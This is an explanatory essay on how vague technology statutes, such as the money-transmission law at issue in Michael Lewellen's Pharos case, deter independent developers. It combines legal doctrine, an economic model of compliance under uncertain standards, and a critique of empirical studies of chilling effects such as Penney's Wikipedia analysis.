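# How unclear technology laws affect independent and open-source developers, and how AI safety law can be drafted with a predictable reach

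## What does it mean to say that an unclear law chills developers?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear a law might be used against them. The phrase entered American legal writing in 1951, and the US Supreme Court made it prominent over the next two decades in cases about free speech and anti-communist statutes, as Penney recounts in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). Lawyers now use it in many other fields, including technology. A statute aimed at banks, device makers or large platforms may be worded broadly enough to cover a student who publishes code in the evenings. Legislatures drafting safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty, because hobbyists and academics work with some of the same models and tools as large companies.

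Michael Lewellen, a programmer in Texas, has written a program called Pharos that collects cryptocurrency donations for crowdfunding campaigns. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Opinion & Order* (2026), he has not published it for fear of prosecution under 18 U.S.C. § 1960, the federal statute against unlicensed money-transmitting businesses. Donations go into a smart contract, a program that runs by itself on a public ledger. The contract forwards the money if the campaign reaches its target by the deadline and refunds the donors if it does not. Lewellen would take a fee and pay for a website where people could use the program, but he would never hold the donations and could not alter the contract once it was live.

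It is hard to say whether that statute covers Pharos. Money transmitting includes "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means", and a conviction can bring five years in prison. Lewellen's lawyers, Norris, Wenthold and colleagues (2026), give his side of the history in *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen*. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that enforces the matching civil registration law, issued guidance in 2013, 2014 and 2019, which they read as excluding people who write such software without controlling the money. From 2023 the Justice Department nonetheless prosecuted the makers of two privacy tools, Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet, on the theory that a money transmitter need not control the funds. The trial court in the Tornado Cash case agreed. Senior FinCEN staff had told prosecutors that Samourai Wallet would fall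 outside the agency's guidance because it never took custody of anyone's cryptocurrency.

A law's actual reach is the people and acts it covers once courts and regulators have interpreted it. Its perceived reach is what people who read or hear about it think it covers. Among cryptocurrency developers, the perceived reach of § 1960 seems to have grown after 2023 because prosecutors changed their argument. Two US senators complained in 2024 that the government's approach left ordinary Americans struggling to work out their obligations. The law's actual reach remains unsettled. One trial court has accepted the wide reading, and no court has ruled on whether the law covers Pharos.

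A chilling effect, by definition, requires the abandoned activity to be lawful, which makes the term hard to apply while the courts are still deciding what the law covers. If higher courts adopt the prosecutors' reading, Lewellen was right to stay away, because the law covers his work. If they reject it, a misreading of the law kept him from at least a year and a half of lawful work.

### Four sources of doubt

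A developer may be unsure whom a law covers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for software and connected devices, applies to products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and a volunteer who accepts donations may wonder whether the donations make the work commercial. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the US Supreme Court recognised uncertainty about whom a statute covers as a form of vagueness.

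A developer may instead be unsure whether the law covers what he does. Lewellen knows that § 1960 applies to people who transfer funds for the public, but he cannot tell whether publishing a tool that others use to transfer funds counts as transferring them. His lawyers say that a person must possess or control funds to transfer them.

A developer may also be unsure how much care the law requires. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate" security measures for personal data, and a developer who knows that the regulation applies may still not know whether a given set-up satisfies it. A legal test like this, whose content courts and regulators settle case by case, is called a standard, while a test fixed in advance, such as a number or a list, is called a rule.

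Last, a developer may not know whether anyone will enforce the law. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, told federal prosecutors not to charge licensing and registration violations under § 1960 in digital-asset cases unless they had evidence that the defendant knew of the requirement and broke it wilfully. The memorandum describes this restraint as "a matter of discretion", not a legal requirement, so a later official can withdraw it. It also does not restrict charges under the part of § 1960 that covers funds the defendant knows to be criminal. And it protects conscientious programmers less than ignorant ones, because a programmer who has read the statute or sued over it has supplied evidence of knowing the requirement.

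These doubts need different remedies. An exemption, which excludes certain people, software or acts from a law, can settle whom the law covers without making the standard of care any clearer. Congress has considered an exemption for developers in Lewellen's position. The Senate Banking Committee's *The CLARITY Act Protects Software Developers While Promoting Responsible DeFi Innovation* describes a provision under which developers who do not control customers' funds would not count as money transmitters. Sumsub (2026) reports that the bill stalled in a Senate procedural vote on September 15, 2026, when it received 49 votes in favor and 50 against but needed 60 to advance, and that it had not become law by October.

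### Who the independent developers are and what they do

An independent developer is a person or small group that writes or studies software without an employer's legal department. A company that is unsure about a law can buy a legal opinion and spread the cost over its sales, but a developer who gives software away has no sales to cover it. An opinion on one statute in one country may cost more than the project will ever earn. Independent developers also often have to pay any fine themselves, and Lewellen would personally serve any prison sentence under § 1960.

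Publication makes the problem worse. Code on a public site is available in every country at once, so its author cannot enter markets one at a time as the law in each becomes clear. The author also cannot easily withdraw the code, because other people keep copies and nobody can alter or remove a contract of the kind Pharos uses. The author usually does not know who the users are. Norris and colleagues emphasize that anyone could start a campaign on Pharos, that Lewellen would not know where the donations came from, and that somebody would probably eventually use it in a way that a prosecutor connects with crime.

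Lewellen is an unusual case because he expects fees, has a business plan, and has four lawyers listed as counsel on his appeal. A developer who drops a weekend project leaves no court file, which is one reason chilling effects are hard to measure.

The simplest response to an unclear law is to drop the work, and finishing it without releasing it has much the same effect. Researchers may carry on with a study but withhold the results. Some projects geoblock, which means refusing downloads or access to users from a given country or state. Others move the work abroad, or change the licence to forbid use in the place whose law worries them. Any of these may be over-compliance, which means taking more precautions than the law requires, up to abandoning the activity. These responses harm different people, though. Geoblocking, for example, lets a developer keep the project but takes it away from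 users in the blocked place.

Developers can also ignore the law, and this may be more common than the literature on chilling suggests. The standard account, which goes back to Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), assumes that people weigh the risk of punishment before acting. Penney objects that people often know too little law to do this, and cites a large body of experiments in which they do not reason that way. In his view, people who are unsure what to do follow what they believe is the social norm. A small project might then geoblock a country because a larger one did, even if nobody at either project had read the statute. This is a reason to include people who have only heard about a law in the definition of perceived reach. Perceived reach can also be too small, because people whom a law covers may carry on without knowing about it.

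### Ambiguity, cost and intended deterrence

Developers also abandon projects for reasons other than a law's unclear wording. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) defines the chilling effect to include deterrence by vague restrictions, excessive costs and disproportionate penalties. This broad definition may do no harm in defending free speech, but it is a problem in drafting a statute, because better wording removes doubt without reducing the burden of complying with a clear duty. Clearer wording may even lead some people to quit, if they had assumed that the law did not apply to them and now learn that it does.

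One way to separate the causes is to imagine that the developer receives an authoritative answer tomorrow. If the law does not apply and work resumes, ambiguity was holding it up. If the law does apply and the developer gives up because the paperwork or the security audit is too expensive, the loss comes from the duty and would have occurred under a perfectly clear text. In a third case, the legislature wanted the activity to stop. Schauer called deterrence of that kind benign and distinguished it from the "invidious" chilling of protected conduct.

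Pharos shows how hard it can be to tell whether an unclear law has held back lawful work. Norris and colleagues say that Lewellen could not comply with the registration rules, because he would neither have custody of the money nor be able to learn who the donors are. A ruling that § 1960 covers him would therefore settle the question but end the project. A prosecutor might say that this is how the law should work, since registration and reporting exist to identify who is moving money, and Pharos hides its supporters' addresses. Lewellen could reply that Congress was regulating intermediaries, and that Pharos has none. The ambiguity has delayed the project either way, but it has deprived the public of a lawful tool only if Lewellen is right that § 1960 does not cover him.

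### Why courts seldom settle the doubt in advance

American courts can strike down a law for being too vague under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. The doctrine requires a criminal law to define what it forbids with "sufficient definiteness that ordinary people can understand what conduct is prohibited", a standard quoted in *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law*, a Congressional Research Service summary. The law must also not encourage arbitrary enforcement. McCarl writes in *Incoherent and Indefensible* that courts only occasionally use the doctrine to invalidate statutes.

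Much of the difficulty dates from *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.*, a 1982 U.S. Supreme Court case about a shop that sold pipes and rolling paper. The shop challenged a local licensing ordinance before anyone had enforced it. The Court held that the shop had to show the ordinance was vague in all of its applications, which it could not do because some of what it sold plainly needed a licence. Justice Marshall, writing for the Court, added that a speculative danger of arbitrary enforcement does not make a law void at that stage. This test gives little help to a developer who can't tell whether a statute covers their work, because most statutes clearly cover some other conduct.

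The Court also allows economic regulation to be less precise than other law. A federal appeals court restated the reasons that year in an opinion reproduced by Justia: the businesses concerned are more likely to know what the law allows, and they can resolve doubts by asking the authorities. That describes a bank much better than it describes someone maintaining a software library alone, who may not know that the agency exists. Civil laws may also be vaguer than criminal ones, and courts apply the strictest test where a law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech.

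To challenge an unclear law in federal court, a developer must have standing, meaning an actual or sufficiently threatened injury. If the developer sues before the law is enforced, that requires a credible threat of prosecution. On March 25, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed Lewellen's claims because he had not shown such a threat. It reasoned that the earlier prosecutions were mainly about money laundering, which he disclaims, and that the Blanche memorandum pointed away from prosecuting cases like his. Norris and colleagues, who appealed on his behalf in April, answer that the government told the same court that it "cannot disclaim an intent to prosecute". The judge may well be right that the risk is low, but the ruling leaves open whether publishing would be a crime, which is what Lewellen sued to find out.

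Even after a regulator brings an enforcement action, a court may refuse to hear the developer's own suit. *Judge Dismisses the Pre-Emptive Lawsuit Consensys Brought Against the SEC Regarding Ethereum* (Zaslowsky, 2024) describes how the software company Consensys sued the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its position on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The SEC had also brought an enforcement action against the company in New York. The court dismissed Consensys's suit as premature, partly because the company could test its arguments in the New York case. A company with lawyers can manage that, but it does little for someone who wanted an answer to avoid becoming a defendant.

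Some advance challenges succeed. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let a political group challenge an Ohio law on false campaign statements. No proceedings were pending against the group, but it had been threatened with prosecution before. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court held that a "subjective" chill was not enough of an injury to sue over. *Chill*, a law-review article on these cases, finds the Court's approach inconsistent and adds that courts rarely recognize claims of chill outside free speech. A developer therefore has a better chance when the challenge concerns publishing code that qualifies as speech than when it concerns running a service or handling data.

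European Union law has a counterpart in the principle of legal certainty, which requires EU rules to be clear and precise enough for people to foresee how they apply. Courts use it to interpret legislation and sometimes to annul it. Developers would again have difficulty getting the question before a court. A private person asking the EU's courts to annul legislation must ordinarily show that it concerns them directly and individually. Since *Plaumann* (1963), the Court of Justice has read "individually" so narrowly that one developer among thousands in the same position will almost never qualify. A national court can refer a question about an EU law's meaning or validity to the Court of Justice, but only in a genuine dispute, because the Court declines hypothetical questions.

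The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, has been more receptive in speech cases. In *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey* (2011), cited in the Columbia Global Freedom of Expression factsheet, it accepted a complaint from a historian whom prosecutors had investigated but not brought to trial. It found the offence of denigrating Turkishness too vague for people to foresee its effects. Akçam could point to an investigation, but a developer who drops a project at the first doubt has no similar evidence to show a judge.

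## Why might doubt about a law's reach deter more than the law itself?

The penalties of a clear law threaten only the people who break it, but those of an unclear law also threaten law-abiding people whom a court might mistake for offenders. Some of them avoid even lawful parts of an activity, and others give it up entirely. Legislators have sometimes wanted this result. Penney writes in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that between 1917 and 1921 two-thirds of US states passed intentionally vague anti-sedition laws to criminalize and chill the labor movement. A vague cybersecurity statute has no such purpose, but people who cannot tell what it covers face much the same choice between limiting their activity and giving it up.

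### Fear of a mistaken verdict

Schauer's explanation starts from the premise, quoted by Penney, that "in law the acknowledged basis of deterrence is the fear of punishment". People who have obeyed the law can have reason for this fear too, because witnesses misremember, juries misjudge, and even a successful defence costs money. Any law that punishes some speech will therefore also deter some lawful speech, though clearer wording reduces the effect.

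A court can err by punishing someone who did nothing wrong or by letting an offender go. Rules that make one mistake rarer usually make the other more common, so lawmakers and judges must decide which is worse. Schauer argues that free speech law should treat wrongful punishment as the worse mistake and set its rules accordingly. American libel law does this by requiring a public official who sues a newspaper to show that it knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Some careless reporters escape liability as a result, but careful ones can publish without worrying about an honest error. The overbreadth doctrine, which has a similar purpose, lets a defendant whose own speech the government may punish challenge a statute because it would silence other people. *Chill* points out that no other area of constitutional law has a comparable doctrine.

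Schauer's account of fear applies to any law that combines penalties with fallible courts, but his remedy assumes that losing lawful speech is worse than failing to punish unlawful speech, because speech has special value. Someone who wants to apply the same remedy to a safety law has to argue that losing lawful software is worse than missing a dangerous product. That may be true for a crowdfunding tool but not for software that controls a power station.

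### How much care people take when the standard is uncertain

Economists have asked whether doubt about the law would change behavior even if people were not fearful. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, assumes that people care only about their average profit. Calfee and Craswell published the analysis in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. In one example, a railroad's sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad saves money by running more risk, but it must pay for the damage if a court finds the risk unreasonable, and it does not know in advance how much risk the court will consider reasonable.

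Call the level of risk *x*, the railroad's benefit B(x), the expected damage L(x), and the chance that the court finds the risk excessive F(x). The railroad's expected profit is

B(x) − F(x)·L(x)

Suppose that x* is the best level for society as a whole, where the benefit of slightly more risk just equals the extra damage. At that level, a small increase in risk changes the railroad's expected profit at the rate

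[1 − F(x*)]·L′(x*) − F′(x*)·L(x*)

If this expression is positive, the railroad will take too much risk, and if it is negative, the railroad will be too careful. The sign depends on two opposing effects. The railroad has a probability of 1 − F(x*) of escaping liability, and to that extent it can ignore the damage it does. But extra care also lowers the chance that it will have to pay anything, and that gain is larger when the full amount it would owe, L(x*), is large. Calfee and Craswell say that earlier models of deterrence typically overlooked this gain because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on the amount of policing and not on how badly the offender behaved.

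The outcome therefore depends heavily on the penalty for a near miss. If a railroad that falls slightly short of the standard has to pay for the entire fire, a little more care can save it a great deal of money. If it has to pay only for the additional damage its shortfall caused, a near miss costs it almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty then always leads to too little care. Fixed fines and criminal convictions are closer to liability for the entire fire, because even a near miss brings a substantial penalty. People may take too much care even when a court is equally likely to set the standard too high or too low.

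A small example with a fixed penalty shows how this can end a project. A developer can buy security precautions at a cost of 1 per unit and will pay a penalty of 50 if she takes fewer than the law requires. A clear rule requires 10 units, so she takes 10. Now replace the rule with a standard such as "reasonable security". She thinks the required level, Z, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Her expected cost is

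C(x) = x + 50 · P(Z > x)

If she takes 10 units as before, she has an even chance of the penalty and an expected cost of 35. Another unit is worth buying as long as it lowers the chance of the penalty by more than two percentage points, since 2% of 50 is 1. She reaches that limit at

x = 10 + 2·√(2 ln(50 / (2√(2π)))) ≈ 14.3

She then has about a 1.6% chance of a penalty, which adds an expected 0.8 to the cost of the precautions, for a total of about 15.1. The unclear standard is no stricter on average than the clear rule, but it costs her about 50% more.

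If the project is worth 12 to her, she comes out 2 ahead under the clear rule and 3.1 behind under the unclear standard, so she drops it. She would drop a project worth 8 even under the clear rule, so that loss comes from the duty. Ambiguity causes the loss of projects worth between 10 and 15.1. Projects worth more than that survive, but their owners pay 5.1 extra.

Greater doubt raises the cost further, though it does not always produce more care:

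| Standard deviation of the required level | Cheapest number of precautions | Chance of the penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear rule) | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 1.6% | 15.1 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 4.8% | 20.7 |
| 12 | 22.1 | 16% | 29.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 69% | 34.6 |

With a standard deviation of 20, each unit of precaution lowers the chance of the penalty by less than two points, so precautions cost more than they save. (The normal curve also puts about a 31% chance on a required level below zero, which can be read as the chance that the law requires no precautions.) The small project drops out. A firm that values its project at 40 stays, takes no precautions, and has about a two-in-three chance of paying the penalty. The public therefore loses the small project and gets no safety precautions from the firm that remains.

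In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov explain why the cost can rise so much faster than the care. A business that has already chosen its best level of care gains little by adjusting it when the law becomes less certain, but the higher chance of a penalty directly reduces its profits. In the table, for example, when the standard deviation goes from 5 to 12, a developer who keeps to 18.3 units faces an expected cost of 30.5, and moving to the new best choice saves her only 0.6. They think this helps explain why large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favorable rules if they are clear. In a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they add that more legal uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to lead to a case.

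Lawmakers who can't remove the doubt could allow for it. If the standard in the example centred on 5.7 units instead of 10, with the same standard deviation of 2, the developer would choose 10 units at an expected cost of 10.8, and the project worth 12 would go ahead. Calfee and Craswell suggest changes of this kind, or changes to the penalty, but concede that very little is known about how changing the stated standard affects actual verdicts. Standard economic advice is to raise penalties when offenders often escape, but they find that it may be right to lower the penalty where uncertainty already makes people too careful.

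### Why small developers leave first

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule usually costs more to write because somebody has to work out in advance how it applies. A standard costs more to use because people must predict what a court will decide, and the court must then decide it. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. If ten thousand software maintainers have the same question about a standard, each has to pay for an answer that the legislature could have paid to work out once.

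Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law is. A rule can contain fifty pages of definitions fixed in advance, and a volunteer without a lawyer may find it as hard to apply as a standard like "reasonable care".

Legal advice costs roughly the same whatever the project is worth. Suppose that an opinion costs 4 and tells the developer in the example exactly how many precautions the law requires. The firm with a project worth 40 should buy it, because the opinion and the precautions together cost 14 on average, compared with 15.1 without advice. The volunteer with a project worth 12 would go ahead if the required precautions turned out to cost 12 or less, which has an 84% chance, and quit otherwise. Her average gain would be about 2.2, which is less than the opinion costs, so she abandons the project without getting advice.

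The developer's decision is worse for other people when the software is free. If the project is worth 12 to its author and another 500 to its users, a company selling it could collect part of the 500 and spend some on precautions or lawyers. A volunteer who collects nothing will usually weigh the risk against her own 12, plus whatever value she puts on helping strangers. She can avoid an expected loss of 3.1 by closing the project, but its users would then lose the 500.

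The example also understates the threat of the penalty, since it treats a 1.6% chance of losing 50 as a cost of 0.8. That makes sense for a company that takes a hundred unrelated risks of the same size, because it can expect to pay the penalty once or twice and can budget for it. For an individual, 50 might be her savings, and a prison sentence can't be averaged out over many projects. Lewellen, for instance, faces the risk of prison and has only one project. Calfee and Craswell show that people who dislike risk have a stronger incentive to take too much care, at least where a violator pays for the full damage.

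### When doubt deters too little

All these figures are calculated as if a developer who falls short will certainly pay the penalty. If she believes that a regulator would pursue her only one time in ten, ignoring the law costs her 5 on average, less than obeying even the clear rule. Under the unclear standard, she drops the project worth 12 only if she puts the chance of enforcement above 24%. Few hobbyists have grounds for an estimate that high, so most who reasoned this way would carry on. If the penalty were 5,000 instead of 50, a chance of about a quarter of one percent would be enough to stop the developer, so a remote possibility of prison may deter people whom a likely fine does not.

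A fine can also deter less when a developer has little money. If a court could seize only 8 units from her, she loses less by ignoring the law than by spending 10 units on precautions. A fine is then hard to deter her with, whether the law is clear or unclear, although she may still fear a criminal record or the stress of a court case.

Unclear standards can even burden small projects less than clear rules do. A rule that demands 10 units of precaution from everybody treats a script for sorting photographs the same as the software in a hospital. A court applying "reasonable care" can require 2 units for the script and 20 for the hospital software. Suppose the script is worth 8 units to its author, who expects a court to require about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Her least burdensome choice comes to about 3.5 units, so she keeps going, whereas the 10-unit rule would have driven her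 out. Kaplow treats this as a problem of fit, in which a rule can cover conduct it should have left alone or miss conduct it should have covered. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by writing several rules for different cases, but they have to foresee the cases, and the resulting law is longer and harder to read.

The advantage of a standard depends on the author knowing that courts will require little of her. If she knows only the phrase "reasonable care" and a news story about a large fine, she may think her script is held to the same standard as a hospital. Guidance and decided cases can correct this over time, but they will do so slowly if enforcement concentrates on large companies, because courts then never get to say how little they would require of a hobbyist.

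### Following other people

Volunteers who reason as Calfee and Craswell assume should often ignore a law that nobody is likely to enforce against them. If they quit anyway, they may fear ruin or badly overestimate the chance of enforcement. They may also be following what they perceive as the social norm, as Penney argues people do when they are unsure. Penney calls the conventional account, which emphasizes fear of punishment, narrow and empirically weak. He traces it partly to the 1970s, when Schauer was writing and legal scholars borrowed heavily from economists who paid little attention to social norms.

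Drawing on the legal scholar Julie Cohen, Penney calls chilling effects "productive" because they produce speech and behavior that conform to a norm, as well as silence. A software maintainer might paste in another project's privacy notice, or add a warning to the download page, without knowing whether any law requires it. A count of abandoned projects would miss this effect because the project stays online.

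The two accounts imply different ways to bring people back. If developers weigh the penalty against the odds of being punished, a smaller fine or a credible promise not to prosecute should change their behavior. If they copy each other, the fine may hardly matter, and a regulator's clarification may have little effect until a respected project acts on it. Copying can also prevent deterrence. Penney's theory suggests that a developer will probably ignore a law if everyone she knows ignores it, however vague the law or large the penalty.

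Both processes may operate at once. A large foundation can pay a lawyer to assess its risks and then publish a cautious policy, which smaller projects adopt because it looks responsible. But the lawyer was advising an organization that has money to lose and is known to regulators. A two-person project that copies the policy takes on precautions designed for the foundation's risks, and it may close if it cannot afford them.

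## How can anyone measure work that was never done?

Economic models can show that an unclear law might drive out lawful projects, but only evidence about real developers can show whether it does, and that evidence is hard to collect. Schauer conceded in 1978 that his assumptions about behavior were "most likely unprovable" (quoted in Penney's *Chilling Effects*, 2016). Penney also cites the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who describes a dilemma for the courts. If judges take people's word that a law deterred them, anyone can claim a chilling effect, but if judges demand proof, often nobody can produce it.

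### Why a project may stop

Statisticians call it an identification problem when several causes would produce the same data. Suppose a maintainer takes down a chat program a week after a new law takes effect and writes that the law left her no choice. She may have been unsure what the law required, or she may have understood her duty and found it too burdensome. She may have read an alarming post about a law that plainly exempts her. She may also be protesting, hoping that angry users will write to their legislators, or she may have lost interest months ago and welcomed a reason to stop.

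Clearer wording might prevent some misreadings, but it wouldn't keep a maintainer who was leaving anyway, and there may be many of those. If 3% of 10,000 hobby projects are abandoned in an ordinary month, about 300 will be abandoned in the month a law takes effect even if none of their maintainers has heard of it. Causes can also combine. If a tired volunteer quits because of the law but would have kept going for only another year without it, the public loses a year of work, not the whole project.

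### Asking developers

Interviews are the best way to learn what a developer thought the law said, where she heard it, and what she did next. Their errors typically come from hindsight. Someone who quit for several reasons may remember the one that reflects best on her, and asking about a law makes it more prominent in her account. People who are still active are also easier to reach than people who have quit. This matters for security researchers, for example, because much of the evidence about them comes from interviews and surveys.

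Surveys reach more people but often record what respondents say they would do, which may differ from what they do. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* reports a survey that presented hypothetical scenarios, including an anti-cyberbullying law, surveillance, and legal notices modelled on US copyright law. Government surveillance and notices addressed to the respondent personally had the greatest effect on people's answers. These answers need caution because, as Penney notes, much research finds that people's stated worries about privacy often don't show in their behavior.

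Asking about past behavior is somewhat better. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* cites a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook data. Of these, 42% said the scandal had changed their behavior on Facebook, and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts. Facebook could have checked the second figure against its records, but nobody could check how many of those people would have left without the scandal.

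### Counting refusals and disappearances

Researchers can also write to companies for permission to study their products and count the refusals. This records how companies actually respond. A refusal shows that an obstacle exists, but it does not show that anyone gave up, because the researcher may go ahead regardless. The company may also have refused for reasons unrelated to the law. The method misses people who were too worried about drawing attention to themselves to ask.

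Each entry in a list of projects that shut down or blocked users in a country is easy to verify. But these lists over-represent protests, because protesters want an audience, and under-represent people who left quietly. They also don't show how many projects there were in total, so 40 closures could be most of a small field or a tiny part of a large one. If 30 of the 40 copied their notice from the same project, they may all have relied on one person's reading of the law.

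Market data solve the denominator problem by covering everyone, including people who never announced anything. Counting apps before and after a privacy law, as the app-store study of the GDPR did, can reveal losses that campaigners missed. The usual mistake is to attribute every change around that date to the law. Even where the law did reduce the number of apps, the count does not separate developers who could not understand their duties from those who understood them but could not afford to comply.

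### Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures

Penney's 2016 study is a well-known attempt to observe a chilling effect in behavior. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney asked whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. He took 48 English-language articles matching terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million.

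To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney had 415 internet users rate them from 1 to 5. They gave an average rating of only 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble for reading about a topic, and 2.62 for how likely they were to avoid the topic if they knew the government was watching.

Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. Since a simple average ignores trends that were already under way, Penney also fitted a model called a segmented regression:

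views = β₀ + β₁·(month) + β₂·(1 if after the disclosures) + β₃·(months since the disclosures) + error

Here β₁ is the earlier monthly trend, β₂ is the sudden change in June, and β₃ is the change in the trend from then on. The estimated sudden drop was 995,085 views, over 30% of the May total. Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, so Penney ran the model again without that article. The drop shrank to 693,617 views, just under 25%, and a monthly rise of about 41,000 views turned into a monthly fall of about 26,000.

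Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month, so the disclosures could explain the remaining 10 points or so. Penney compared the 30 most sensitive articles with less worrying ones. The sensitive articles lost about 26% of their views, while articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", lost 2%. A group of 23 articles about security agencies lost about 19%. Penney calls that loss statistically insignificant in his text, but his appendix lists a p-value of 0.010, which would ordinarily count as significant. After he corrected for similarity between neighboring months, the loss for the security agency articles shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the loss for the sensitive articles was still 25%.

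The strongest challenge to Penney came in court, after the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used him as an expert witness. The Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. He suggests that one possible reason for the peak is the Boston Marathon bombing, which drew attention to terrorism that April.

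A model that allows for a break only in June 2013 can show one there even if the trend changed earlier. For example, monthly views might start at 10 in January 2012, rise by 10 a month until April 2013, and then fall by 10 a month, with nothing new happening in June. Lines fitted separately to the months before June and the months from June onward would still put June's views about 35 below the level that the earlier trend predicted, and would show a rising trend turning into a falling one.

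Salzberg adds that the comparison articles had followed a different trend from the sensitive ones before June, so they were a poor basis for estimating how the sensitive ones would have trended without the disclosures. He also extended the data to 2018 and found no long-term decline from the pre-disclosure level.

Penney (2019) answers in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that Salzberg drew attention to articles such as "Iran" and "Nigeria", which few people considered sensitive. Views of each of the four articles with the highest sensitivity scores, including "car bomb" and "improvised explosive device", rose before June and fell afterwards. Penney also showed this pattern for one of the four, "ammonium nitrate", after replacing an April spike of 138,363 views with 49,316, the average of the neighboring months. He denies that his method assumes a peak in May. To test the rival explanation,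 he compared models with breaks in March, April, May and June, leaving out one data point at a time.

The court dismissed the case in December 2019, before the argument went to trial, because Wikimedia had too little evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*.

The April peak makes it hard to trust Penney's estimate of the sudden drop, and the later data weaken his suggestion that the effect might be permanent. Some avoidance remains plausible. Penney cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the same disclosures. He also cites Preibusch, who found that changes in privacy behavior "faded quickly". None of these studies measured the effect of an unclear statute. Reading an encyclopedia was plainly legal, and Penney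 doubts that fear of prosecution can fully explain his results.

### Bedi's experiment

An experimenter can avoid the problem of coincidental events by imposing a restriction and watching what people write. Suneal Bedi, who teaches business law and ethics at Indiana University, did this in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, volume 35) to test whether restrictions on online posts deter speech they were not aimed at. According to *Not the (Speech) Chilling Effect We Think*, from the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, the substance of what people said did not change, but their tone became slightly more positive. Bedi also argues that weak moderation can silence members of marginalized groups, who may not feel comfortable on a platform without moderation. If he is right, removing a restriction does not reveal how people would speak if nothing deterred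 them.

Penney's broader theory is that chilling effects push people to conform as well as to keep quiet. If so, a more positive tone is itself a chilling effect. The change in tone may be trivial in a restaurant review, but if a security researcher changes "anyone can open this lock" to "this lock could be stronger", users might not get a warning they need.

Bedi's experiment also couldn't reproduce the stakes, because no researcher can threaten volunteers with prison. A small chance of a ruinous penalty may be what stops an independent developer. People who join a writing experiment have also already agreed to write something, whereas a developer can decline to start. Bedi's result is therefore good evidence against the assumption that any restriction on speech will silence people, but it is much weaker evidence about whether someone will risk a criminal charge over months of unpaid work.

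Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Traunmuller and co-authors preregistered a prediction that hate speech laws would make people in the United States and Germany censor themselves, but their findings contradicted it. They used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half the participants see one extra, sensitive statement, so the difference between the two groups' averages shows how many people agree with it without revealing who they are. Festic, Buchi and colleagues, by contrast, report self-censorship in a representative sample of people confronted with digital surveillance.

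### Watching for a reversal

If a legal threat keeps people from doing something, some of them should do it once the threat is removed. Congress created a test of this in December 2016 with the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which stops businesses from using contracts or legal threats to suppress honest reviews. *Can Regulation Restore Authenticity* finds that reviews on the travel site TripAdvisor became more negative and more detailed after the law. Kesari, in *'Right to Yelp Laws' and the Reputational Sanctions Market*, finds no evidence that the same law changed the text of reviews. He also estimates that a similar Illinois law led to about 30 more negative reviews a month and 1.5 fewer troll-like ones, though the result was not statistically significant.

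Even a clear reversal in these reviews would not show that unclear wording had silenced anyone, because Congress removed a threat rather than clarifying the wording of a law. To isolate the effect of wording, a regulator or court would have to explain what a law means without changing its duties or penalties. Researchers could then compare developers who had received an answer to their question about the law with similar developers who were still waiting.

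Legislators often relax a duty in the same amendment that clarifies it, so developers may return because compliance became easier rather than because the law became clearer. Volunteers who stay away may have found another hobby or never heard about the change. A return is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of unclear law than a continued absence.

### Who produces the evidence

The people who know most about a law's effect on developers often want to change the law. A developer who opposes it has a reason to blame it for a project's closure, and a campaign group has a reason to collect such stories, which can also benefit large companies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement* accuses social media platforms of "weaponizing" claims about chilling effects to resist regulation. The Centre also takes a side, arguing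 that such regulation encourages more speech, especially by women and minorities.

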